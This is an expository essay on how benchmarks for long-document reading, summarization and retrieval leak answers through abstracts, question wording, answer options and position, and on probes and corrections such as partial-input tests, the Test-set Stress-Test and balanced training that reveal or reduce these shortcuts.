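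Another weakness of the task is that a system can identify a paper without finding the fact in the query. A sentence about hanging steel panels below the low-tide line may repeat nothing from the paper's abstract. But if that abstract is about corrosion in harbors, it could still be the closest match, since the candidates come from about two dozen fields with roughly 400 papers each. The designers describe systems that see only titles and abstracts as blind to the content they must match. That seems too strong, because the paper's subject may be enough to identify it.

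Harder variants of the diagnostic address part of this. One draws all the candidates from the same field, so the subject is a less useful clue. Another paraphrases the queries, so a system can't find the paper by searching for the exact sentence. The most direct check would still be to run the same retriever on titles and abstracts, then on full texts, and count the queries it gets right only with the full text.

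### When full text changes the score

Singh and colleagues came close to the four-version design with SciDQA, a set of 2,937 questions that peer reviewers asked about machine-learning papers and the papers' authors answered. Reviewers have the whole paper and ask about what remains unclear, so their questions should be harder to answer from an abstract. The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three language models rated the answers, and the overall average combines their ratings with ROUGE and two other measures of similarity to the authors' answers.

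| Text supplied | Overall average | Judges' average | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.5 | 63.4 | 9.0 |
| Title and abstract | 50.6 | 66.1 | 11.7 |
| Three retrieved passages | 46.6 | 53.1 | 28.5 |
| Full text | 54.0 | 66.8 | 26.2 |

The full text scored 3.4 points higher than the abstract overall, but only 0.7 points higher in the judges' ratings. Most of the overall gain came from ROUGE, which rises when an answer reuses the paper's wording. The abstract probably doesn't answer the reviewers' questions, despite the judges' similar ratings, because the model scored 63.4 points when given only the question. The model may have learned enough about machine learning to answer well without the paper, its training data may have included the papers, or the judges may have been too generous to answers that only sounded right.

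Whether more text helps can also depend on the model. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 systematic reviews, which combine the evidence on a medical treatment. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used and answers whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. It can also answer that the effect is uncertain or the data insufficient.

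Most of the weakest models did better with only abstracts. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, a medical model, gained the most accuracy, 24.8%. The best models usually did better with full text, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8% from it. Polzak and colleagues attribute the weak models' results to trouble with long inputs, which is plausible. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B also failed to give a valid answer to more than 40% of the questions in the main experiment, so shorter inputs may have helped it follow the answer format as much as they helped it understand the studies.

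DeepSeek R1's gain probably understates the value of full text. Only 114 of the 329 studies had full text available, so the "full text" condition still consisted largely of abstracts. Annotators also dropped a question if too few of its studies gave the necessary numbers, most often because the abstracts left out the outcome or its statistics. This made the remaining questions more likely to be answerable from abstracts. However, 4.8% of 284 questions is about 14 at most, few enough that chance could account for part of the difference.

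Full text can also supply more facts without making the final product noticeably better. *Affinage* (Di Bernardo and Cheeseman, 2026) uses one language model to extract experimental findings about each human gene from abstracts, and another to combine them into a short account of what the gene does. To find out what the abstracts left out, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman repeated the process with full papers for 100 test genes. On the 76 genes they could compare, the first model extracted 1,075 findings from full papers, 16.2% more than the 925 from abstracts, but extraction used about 15 times as many tokens.

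A third model then judged the accounts, preferring the full-text version 20 times and the abstract version 24 times, with 33 ties. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman conclude that abstracts are the right default for this work. The lower cost of abstracts makes that reasonable, but the evidence that full text adds no quality is weaker. They could obtain only about 46% of the cited papers in full, and a split of 20 to 24 is compatible with a modest advantage for either version. A judge that rates overall quality may also give little weight to an extra experimental detail, even if a biologist would need it.

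*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested reading in a literature search. The benchmark gives a system a research question as it stood at the start of a real project and asks for earlier papers that, according to the project's lead researchers, inspired the work or could have. The metric is Recall@20, the share of those papers that a system places in its top 20. Some questions covered the whole project, and others approached it from one subfield.

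In the main experiments, the search agents saw only titles and abstracts. Kim and colleagues then let a GPT-4.1 agent read more, testing six options on 50 questions of each type: a paper's introduction, its methods, its bibliography, the introduction and bibliography together, the full paper, or a section the agent chose. None of these changed Recall@20 by more than 0.04. On the subfield questions, the best option reached 0.50, while the retrieval program the agent used for searching scored 0.55 by itself.

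The researchers take this as a sign that the difficulty lies in knowing what to search for, since reading can't help with a paper that the agent never finds. About half of the relevant papers never appeared in any of the agents' searches, which supports this interpretation. But the experiment is weak evidence about the value of reading full papers. The search tool still searched only abstracts, and every reading used part of the five-round budget that the agent also needed for searching. Even the "full paper" setting was limited to 12,000 characters, about 41% of a typical paper's body.

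### When an abstract is the right input

An abstract-only system may be the sensible choice for some tasks. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman wanted a general description of each of about 19,000 genes, and they accepted that details found only in methods, results or supplements would be missing. Polzak and colleagues note that many systems in use answer questions from abstracts alone because publishers' licenses restrict the full papers. A benchmark for such systems should supply abstracts, since that is what they will have in use.

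*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of tests, includes NarrativeQA but gives models only the story summaries, as its description states. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer questions about a page of plot summary. Letting models answer from a summary is a fault only when a benchmark's builders present the score as evidence that a system can read the whole book or paper.

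A benchmark can also supply the full text of papers and still ask questions that need only a small part of it. *Who Gets Cited Most?* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) introduced SciTrek, which gives models collections of complete scientific articles totalling up to about a million tokens. The questions concern only titles, authors and references, such as the largest number of authors on any article in the collection, so a system could answer all of them from the title pages and reference lists. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the questions do not engage deeply with the articles' content. SciTrek is still a fair test of finding and combining facts scattered through a very long input, but a perfect score would not be evidence that a model had understood any of the articles' methods or results.

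## Testing with the document or question withheld, and training a probe on the benchmark

Even if the evidence is spread evenly, a system may be able to answer a benchmark's questions without the document. Suppose the question about why the bridge closed came with four options: a cracked steel bearing, a parade, a shortage of paint and a visit from the mayor. Most people would choose the bearing without opening the report. A question can also hint at its own answer, and a language model may have memorized the document during training. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy with the text supplied can't show whether an answer came from that text, from prior expectations or from memory.

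A partial-input test withholds an input that the task should require, usually the document or the question, and measures how well a system does without it. The question-only runs on QASPER and SciDQA were partial-input tests.

### Withholding the passage or the question

In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton ran partial-input tests on five popular reading benchmarks. To withhold the question, they kept each passage and its answer but attached a random question. To withhold the passage, they replaced it with random text. If the task required choosing among words in the passage, they scattered the candidate words through the random text. The table shows some of their results. SQuAD's figures are F1 scores out of 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

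| Benchmark | Both inputs | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 18 | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| bAbI, task 20 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Children's Book Test, named entities | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

bAbI has 20 tasks, each with short artificial stories and questions that a program generated from templates. Networks that never saw the real question got more than 50% right on 14 of the 20, and on task 20 they made no mistakes. The templates use only about 150 different words, which probably leaves so few plausible answers that a network can learn which one usually goes with a given story. On task 3, the passage-only network scored 60% and the network with both inputs only 39%. That result says more about how badly the second network had learned than about the task.

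The CNN and Who-did-What benchmarks both ask for a name missing from a sentence about a news story, but CNN uses codes in place of names, while Who-did-What keeps the real ones. A network given only the question scored 41.8% on Who-did-What, well above the roughly 29% expected from guessing among an average of 3.5 candidates. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the network had memorized facts about particular people.

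SQuAD held up best, and they called it unusually carefully designed. But its question-only score of 4.0 was almost inevitable, because a system answers SQuAD questions by copying words from the passage, which is hard to do when the passage is gibberish. The passage-only score of 14.8 is more informative, since it shows that a network could seldom guess which phrase a question would ask about.

These results came from older networks that had learned little beyond each benchmark's training data, so a high question-only score pointed to a pattern in the questions. A current language model can write an answer without copying it from the passage, and it may have trained on the Wikipedia articles that SQuAD uses. Its high score without the passage could come from a pattern in the questions or from facts it learned in training.

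### No-document scores on long-document benchmarks

Builders of long-document benchmarks have responded by publishing the scores models get without the document. *LongBench* (2023) suggested subtracting this score from the ordinary one to correct for memorized answers. Without any text, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 31.7 on HotpotQA, one of its sets of Wikipedia questions, but 4.7 on NarrativeQA.

Its successor, *LongBench v2* (2024), has 503 questions about long texts such as novels, reports and code repositories. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) uses whole online discussions with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. Questions in these three tests have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. *LC-Eval* (2025) mixes several tasks in English and Arabic. The table gives scores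 out of 100.

| Benchmark | Systems | With document | Without document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGAL, single-paragraph questions | Average of 12 models | 73 | 31 |
| LongBench v2 | GPT-4o | 50.1 | 33.1 |
| LC-Eval | GPT-4o | 75.9 | 56.4 |
| LongSocialBench | Average of 18 models | 43.9 | 38.0 |

MGAL's questions depend heavily on the reports. After correction for guessing, models scored about 64% on average with the report and 8% without it. The few questions that models can answer without the report tend to involve famous facts. In one sample question, the model must pick the year that a paragraph treats as the culmination of efforts to change gender norms, from 2020, 2025, 2030 and 2040. Anyone who has heard of the UN's 2030 Agenda can guess the answer. A model without the report also answered 2030 when asked for a less famous date, the year a certain initiative began, but the correct answer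 was 2016.

Option C is correct for about 30% of the questions in *LongBench v2*, so always answering C is a better baseline than the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o scored 33.1% without the documents, only slightly above that baseline. The evidence that it can answer without the document is stronger for questions about a single document, where it scored 40.0% without the document and 48.6% with it. *LongBench v2* suggests that the models had seen some of these texts in training.

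LongSocialBench looks worse. The average model gained only six points from reading the whole discussion, and after the correction for guessing, about two thirds of its score was available without it. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the no-discussion scores limited and take them as support for the benchmark's validity. The discussions do contain the answers, since human readers got 72.4% and the best model about 60%, but a typical model's score mostly measures something other than reading. Part of that comes from the options, which alone were enough to score 31.5%.

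Without the text, GPT-4o scores 56.4 on LC-Eval, nearly three quarters of its score with the text. GPT-4o generated the benchmark's data, so its guesses may fit those questions better than another model's would.

How much the answer options reveal about the correct answer depends on how people write them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which language models saw only the answer choices and still beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, with no evidence that they were relying on memory. The same study found no such leak in a set of four-option law questions, and attributes this to the wording of the options.

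Some builders use several models to find individual questions that can be answered without the document. For *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long case files, three models tried all 1,604 questions without the files and could abstain if unsure. The builders dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the models answered correctly. *EpiQAL* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) asks about research articles on tropical diseases and does not tell models how many options are correct. Without the article, the share of factual questions answered exactly right fell from 0.78 to 0.12. Picking one option at random would have scored about 0.25, so the models probably often abstained or chose too many options. A no-document score below chance therefore doesn't directly measure how little a model knows.

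### Training a probe on the benchmark's own answers

A no-document run measures what a model can already do, and it can miss a pattern that a model would need some examples to learn. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the proposed remedy is a trained probe: a model that trains on part of a benchmark, with an essential input withheld, and then tries to answer the rest. The researchers call their procedure the Test-set Stress-Test and used it on image and video benchmarks. For 400 questions, it would work like this:

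1. Split the questions at random into five folds of 80.
2. Remove the images or videos, leaving only the questions and any answer options.
3. Train a language model on four of the folds, 320 questions in all, together with their gold labels.
4. Score the trained model on the 80 questions it has not seen. On a multiple-choice question, its score is the probability it gives to the correct option. On a numerical question, it earns partial credit for a close answer.
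5. Start again with a fresh copy of the model and hold out a different fold, until every fold has had its turn.

Each question now has a score from a model that never trained on it. A high score means that a system can probably answer the question without the image. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

The average still mixes remembered knowledge with patterns in the test. To separate them, Brown and colleagues subtract the score that the same model gets before training:

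learned from the test = trained score − untrained score.

If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.80 before training on the other folds and 0.82 after, it could already recall the answer or work it out. If the probability on another question rises from 0.25 to 0.85, the model must have learned something from those folds that gives the answer away.

The main experiments used Qwen2-7B, a small open language model. VSI-Bench has questions about the number, size and position of objects in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench has similar questions about images. VideoMME covers videos more generally. MMMU tests specialist knowledge across many subjects, and MMStar has questions chosen because they seemed to need the image. The differences were calculated from unrounded scores.

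| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

Without any video, training raised the VSI-Bench score from 24.7 to 42.7. The patterns in the answers are easy to find afterward. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". The dishwashers average 90 centimeters along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3, so a model that has learned the average can usually estimate a dishwasher's length closely without the video.

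The probe, Qwen2-7B, learned almost nothing from MMMU, yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. The probe's result therefore doesn't show that the questions require the images. Because the probe learned so little from the test, GPT-4o probably relied on knowledge it already had, and spreading the answers more evenly would not prevent that.

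Comparing MMStar with VSI-Bench shows why an ordinary no-image run isn't enough. The untrained model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two sets looked equally sound. After training, it scored 29.5 on MMStar and 39.1 on the VSI-Bench questions.

Differences of around five points deserve little weight. When Brown and colleagues counted correct answers on MMMU instead of averaging probabilities, the difference changed from −0.7 to +5.4 points, the same as MMStar's. Training also teaches a model the expected answer format. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and the researchers gave those answers the credit a random guess would earn. Marking them wrong would have raised the difference from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but the increase would have reflected format, not flaws in the questions.

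Random folds can also inflate the score if several questions are about the same scene, because the probe may learn about that scene from the training folds. Keeping all the questions about a scene in one fold lowered the VSI-Bench difference only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

Brown and colleagues call the score a stress test for designers instead of a forecast of how models will perform, since a fairly tested model wouldn't have trained on the test's answers. But models can still learn the same patterns from other data. The team used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms and trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without them, so most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding didn't depend on seeing the videos.

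The scores for individual questions are less dependable than the average. Brown and colleagues built a second probe from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and gave it hand-made features such as an object's average size in the training folds. It scored well above a frequency baseline on VSI-Bench, which supports the overall diagnosis. But only 68 of the 200 questions that the language model ranked as most suspicious were among the forest's top 1,000. Two unrelated lists of those sizes, drawn from the 5,130 questions, would share about 39. The probes used different ranking scores, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a designer should still inspect flagged questions before rewriting or removing them.

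### Adapting the probe to documents

Brown and colleagues did not test documents. The following is an adaptation of their procedure, and its numbers are hypothetical.

In the benchmark of 400 documents, each with ten parts, the essential input is the text. The probe could instead receive only the position, length and section heading of each part, and the length of the whole document. It would train on 320 documents to learn which parts tend to hold the answer, then choose one part in each of the other 80. After five rounds, each with a different 80 held out, every document would have a score.

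A random forest has no prior knowledge to subtract, so a natural comparison is the best rule that always returns the same part. Always returning the first part finds 160 of the 400 answers, or 40%. Suppose that the 60 documents with the answer in the last part are the only ones whose last part has the heading "Recommendations". The probe could learn to choose the last part when it sees that heading and the first part otherwise, which would find 220 answers, or 55%. The 15-point gain over the position rule would come from the headings.

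To look for leaks in the questions, the designer could use a second probe, a language model trained on the questions and any answer options without the documents. The designer can again subtract the untrained model's score. To look for summary leaks, the designer could add the abstract to the probe's input and see how much the score rises.

Two of Brown and colleagues' precautions apply here too. The designer should keep all questions about the same document in one fold, and do the same for documents that share a template or are near copies. The features must not contain the answers to the held-out questions. A feature such as "how often this heading marks the right part" is legitimate if it is computed only from the training folds. To check, the designer can shuffle the held-out gold labels and confirm that none of the features change.

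Published work on other tasks suggests that such probes can reveal a lot. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained to tell human from machine writing using 27 features that don't depend on which words appear, such as sentence length and punctuation rates. On three sets of scientific text, four formatting features, including the rates of line breaks and long dashes, were enough to separate the two almost perfectly.

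A closer parallel comes from tests in which a language model judge must find the step where an AI agent went wrong, with the agent's log serving as the document. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 logs of 30 steps each from an agent playing a text game. A rule that chose the last step with any written reasoning was right 310 times, even though it ignored what the reasoning said. It worked because the benchmark's builders had created each error by inserting an instruction into the agent's prompt, and the steps after that point contained no reasoning. A rule that always chose the last or next-to-last step was right only twice, so testing that rule alone would have suggested that the logs had no end-of-document shortcut.

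The wording of the steps also revealed the errors. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scored each step separately, using five folds with no tasks in common. It found the error in all 311 logs without comparing steps, although the benchmark is meant to test that comparison. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that in some other collections, where few failures have a real decisive step, the gold label is usually the point where the agent gives up, so choosing the last step is almost always right.

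### What a failed probe leaves open

The position rule was right in only two of 311 logs, but its failure doesn't show that the benchmark is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that even testing every input separately may not be enough. The paper used SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs. Given the first sentence, the premise, a system decides whether the second, the hypothesis, is true, false or neither.

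To make their point, they designed a version with a code word in each sentence. The two code words together determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | True | Neither | False |
| C in premise | False | True | Neither |
| E in premise | Neither | False | True |

Every row and every column contains all three labels, so neither code word alone predicts the label. If only the code words distinguish the examples, a probe given one sentence can do no better than chance, while a system given both can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

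Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, which cut its errors by 15%. Some of this gain may be fair, since the noun "train" is weak evidence that a boy is playing with toys. "Camera" is harder to defend as evidence that a boy isn't crying. The classifier had apparently learned from its training examples that people smile for cameras.

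A document benchmark leaks answers through word overlap if the correct passage is usually the one that shares the most words with the question. A probe given only the question, or only positions and headings, can't find that passage, but a simple word-matching search would, because it uses both the question and the document. Designers therefore need to run simple methods on the full input as well as on partial inputs.

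### Whether models use the pattern a probe finds

Even when a probe finds a shortcut, models given the full input may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI and a related dataset. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, then rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert was false under the original premise, which put her in a lush green field, but true under the new one, which put her in the Sahara.

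A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times and get the edited version wrong. The full-input model, RoBERTa, got about three quarters of the 600 edited examples right, although it had trained on data full of shortcuts. It did badly on one kind of edit, with only 42% accuracy when the label changed from "neither" to "true". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that successful partial-input probes are "agnostic warning signs". That seems right, although accuracy of about three quarters doesn't fully support their paper's title. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that full-input models may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

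When a model and a classifier with limited input get similar scores, comparing their results question by question can also help show whether they rely on the same clues. On another set of 163 agent failures, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the words of the current step each got 82 right. They shared only 36 correct answers, fewer than the roughly 41 expected by chance, so GPT-4.1 was probably not relying on the same clues as the classifier.

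The most direct check is to move the clue and leave the answer where it is. Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error in the 311 game logs, so that the last step with reasoning was no longer the wrong one. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the benchmark, lost 4 and 9 points. Two smaller models trained on the benchmark's labels had scored almost 100% on the original logs, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. With the added text, the larger model lost 31 to 36 points across two training runs, and the smaller lost 98 to 99.

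## What skewed benchmarks do to models and rankings

Many benchmarks include both a training set and a test set, usually drawn from the same pool of documents, so if answers cluster near the start in one, they do in the other. Training adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors. When nine answers in ten are in the first sentence, favoring that sentence removes many errors long before the model can match a question to its evidence. The test set won't expose this shortcut, because it also scores well there.

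### A reader trained on first sentences

In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem with an extreme case. They trained BERT only on the SQuAD training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage, about a third of the total (28,263 of 87,599). On SQuAD's ordinary development set, where answers occur throughout the passage, BERT's F1 was 37.5. It scored 85.1 when trained instead on the same number of questions drawn at random, so the smaller training set does not explain the low score.

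| Training of BERT | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training questions | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| First-sentence questions only | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Same, with a fixed correction | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
| Same, with a learned correction | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

On questions whose answers were in the first sentence, the model trained on skewed data scored only three points below the model trained on all the data. A test set with the same skew would have made it seem good at reading comprehension.

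To correct the problem, Ko and colleagues paired BERT with a bias model that knows only where the training answers lie. BERT gives each word *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of starting the answer, and the bias model gives it a value *b*ᵢ based on position alone. During training, the two combine:

combined probability of word *i* ∝ exp(log *p*ᵢ + *g* log *b*ᵢ).

The researchers calculate the training error from this combined probability. Because the bias model already favors the first sentence, BERT gains little by favoring it too, and has to reduce the error by finding the right words within the sentence. At test time, they remove the bias model and use BERT's probabilities alone. They handle the end of the answer the same way.

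F1 depends heavily on the weight *g*. Ko and colleagues set log *b*ᵢ to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others. With *g* fixed at 1, the bias model therefore multiplies the probability of first-sentence words by only *e*, or about 2.7, before rescaling. BERT could still gain a lot by learning the position pattern, and its F1 reached only 42.2. When training adjusted *g* for each question, it averaged 7.4, a factor of about 1,700. The bias model then accounted for nearly all of the position pattern, and F1 rose to 81.6.

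Shuffling the sentences of each training passage worked just as well, with an F1 of 81.9. Ko and colleagues reject shuffling as a general solution because a model can't learn to combine sentences from scrambled text. The objection is reasonable, though most SQuAD questions need only one sentence. The learned correction was less successful on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles. When BERT was trained on 17,000 questions with answers in the first sentence, the correction raised its F1 from 28.0 to 44.5. Training on 17,000 questions with answers elsewhere gave 56.2 without any correction.

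### Summarizers that kept choosing the opening

News summarizers learned the same reliance on position from CNN/Daily Mail. In *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021) trained three versions of a network that selects sentences. One received both the content and position of each sentence, one only the content, and one only the position. They tested all three on CNN/Daily Mail and on XSum, where an article's opening is a much poorer summary. The table gives the average of three ROUGE scores.

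| System | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Content and position | 32.3 | 10.3 |
| Content only | 29.2 | 11.4 |
| Position only | 31.3 | 9.9 |
| Lead baseline | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The network given only sentence positions scored higher than the one given only words on CNN/Daily Mail, but lower on XSum. The network given both did worse on Xsum than the words-only network because it chose sentences from the first tenth of the article far more often than the best sentences occur there. The gaps on XSum are small partly because even the best possible selection of sentences scores only 21.2.

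Xing and colleagues tried to reduce the summarizer's reliance on position by adding a second network that predicts, from the summarizer's internal representation of a sentence, which tenth of the article the sentence came from. They trained the summarizer to make those predictions fail while still choosing good sentences. Its score rose from 10.3 to 10.6 on XSum but fell by 0.1 on CNN/Daily Mail. A version of the learned correction that had worked for BERT did not help here. Position always identified the correct sentence in Ko's experiment, but in news it is a strong but imperfect clue, which may make it harder to separate from real importance.

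In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) instead changed the order of sentences within articles. They trained a summarizer called BanditSum on CNN/Daily Mail articles with the sentences either in their normal order or shuffled, and tested each version on five arrangements of the validation articles. The results are again average ROUGE scores.

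| Test articles | Trained on normal order | Trained on shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 33.9 | 30.9 |
| Shuffled | 26.2 | 29.7 |
| Reversed | 20.7 | 29.8 |
| Unrelated sentence at the top | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| Unrelated sentence among the first three | 31.1 | 30.1 |
| Average | 28.7 | 30.1 |

Normal training is three points ahead on the ordinary test but 1.4 points behind on the average over five arrangements. That average depends on which arrangements the researchers include, and some, such as reversed news stories, are not texts anyone needs summarized. A more realistic test uses 100 unaltered test articles whose important sentences come late. On these, BanditSum scored 21.6, barely above lead-3's 20.2, while the best possible selection scored 42.2. Across the whole test set, about 70% of the sentences BanditSum chose were also in lead-3, compared with 27% for the best possible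 selection.

These older experiments used small networks trained on a single dataset, whereas current language models learn from enormous mixtures of text and are often tested on a benchmark without training on it. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the one document that answers a question at five different places among 20 documents. In English, accuracy at the best and worst places differed by 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, but by only 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions, 2.1 points is about ten answers and could be due to chance. The accuracy of two DeepSeek models varied even less across positions when they reasoned at length before answering.

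The evidence on current summarizers is mixed. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles were closest to whichever article came first, especially in meaning. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), changing the order of the articles typically moved ROUGE-1 by less than two points out of 100. Both findings could be right, since ROUGE would miss part of a shift in meaning. For single texts, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports average similarities of 0.83 to 0.86 between summaries and the beginning of the source, against 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle and end. Some of this small difference may be justified if the beginnings contain more of the main points.

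### Training search models on a controlled skew

A bias toward early text is still easy to find in dense retrievers, the models behind many current search systems. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors, or lists of numbers, and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had an nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, of 85.2 out of 100 on SQuAD questions whose answers started in the first 100 characters of the passage, but 71.1 when they started after the first 500. BM25, an older method that matches words regardless of their position, showed no such decline.

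In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) moved the same evidence sentence to different places in a document and found that retrievers scored the document higher when the sentence came first. The preference was strongest in two models trained on MS MARCO, where relevant passages mostly lie near the top. This suggested skewed training data as a possible cause, but those models also differed from the others in other ways. Isolating the cause required changing the positions in the training data while keeping everything else the same.

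Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, did this with English Wikipedia articles of 256 to 8,192 characters. They divided each article into equal thirds and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write one search query for each third that the other two thirds could not answer. Some queries did not meet this requirement, so the team checked them with three rerankers, which process a query and a passage together and score how well they match. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* had found that the position of the evidence barely affects rerankers. The team kept a query only if every reranker scored its intended third at least 0.3 higher than both of the others.

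About 481,000 of 2.9 million queries passed. As a further check, a language model looked for the answer in each third of an article separately, without knowing which third the query was meant for. It found the answer only in the intended third for 90% of the audited queries that had passed, and for 51% of the queries on which at least one reranker had preferred a different third.

Although the team had requested a query for each third of an article, 70% of the surviving queries were about the beginning. Training on that mix would have built in the skew under study, so the team sampled equal numbers from five groups of article lengths. They made four training sets of about 40,900 queries each: one about beginnings, one about middles, one about ends, and a balanced one with a third of each.

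Training eight base models on each of the four sets took 32 runs. The models had between 110 million and 1.1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some processed text in both directions and others only from left to right, and one had no explicit encoding of word positions. For each model, all training settings except the data stayed the same across runs.

All eight models retrieved best near the position that their training queries had emphasized. On the SQuAD questions, when the answer was in the first 100 characters, Qwen3-0.6B had an nDCG of 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. When the answer was past the 500th character, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively.

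A likely explanation is that one vector has to represent a whole document. If every training query concerns the opening, training doesn't penalize a vector that represents only the opening. Yu and colleagues also attribute the result to shortcut learning, though they call this a hypothesis.

### The Position Sensitivity Index

To compare such patterns across models, Yu and colleagues used the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI), which they credit to the published version of *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* and which *PosIR* uses too. If *s* is the set of scores a system gets at each position, then

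PSI = 1 − min(*s*) / max(*s*).

After training on beginnings, Qwen3-0.6B's scores ran from 0.672 down to 0.407, so its PSI was 1 − 0.407/0.672 = 0.39, meaning its worst score was 39% below its best. A PSI of zero means position makes no difference. The table gives PSI on the SQuAD questions for five of the models and the average nDCG after balanced training.

| Model | Beginnings | Middles | Ends | Balanced | Average nDCG, balanced |
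|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 | 0.487 |
| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.543 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 | 0.283 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 | 0.655 |

GPT-2-medium's PSI is 0.592 after training on beginnings and 0.080 after balanced training. Yu and colleagues report that balanced training lowers PSI on these questions by 57% to 87% relative to each model's worst skewed training set. Relative to each model's best skewed set, the reduction is still 39% to 76%. Balanced training caused little or no loss of accuracy. It gave the highest average nDCG for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the highest for the other three.

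PSI needs to be reported with the scores. Balanced GPT-2-medium looks steadier than balanced Longformer by PSI, but Longformer scores higher at its worst position than GPT-2-medium does on average. PSI also uses only the highest and lowest scores, so chance variation pushes it above zero, especially when the questions are split into many small groups.

The questions at one position may also be harder than those at another. BM25 ignores position, yet its scores on the SQuAD questions in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* ranged from 76.6 to 81.4, a PSI of 0.06. The balanced Qwen3-0.6B's PSI of 0.068 is therefore about as low as anyone could expect.

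To separate position from content, Yu and colleagues used 15,000 queries held back from training and moved the third of each article that contained the answer to the beginning, middle or end. These moves changed the average nDCG of ModernBERT-base, another of the eight models, by up to 38 points after training on beginnings, but by less than one point after balanced training. This is strong evidence that the answer's physical position matters, not just the query's subject.

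Training data is not the only source of position preferences, however. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small language models from scratch to repeat lists of 64 items in any order. Every item counted equally, but the models still tended to start from the beginning of the list. T5, which processes its input in both directions, did not. Even a balanced training set may therefore leave some position preference, depending on the model's design.

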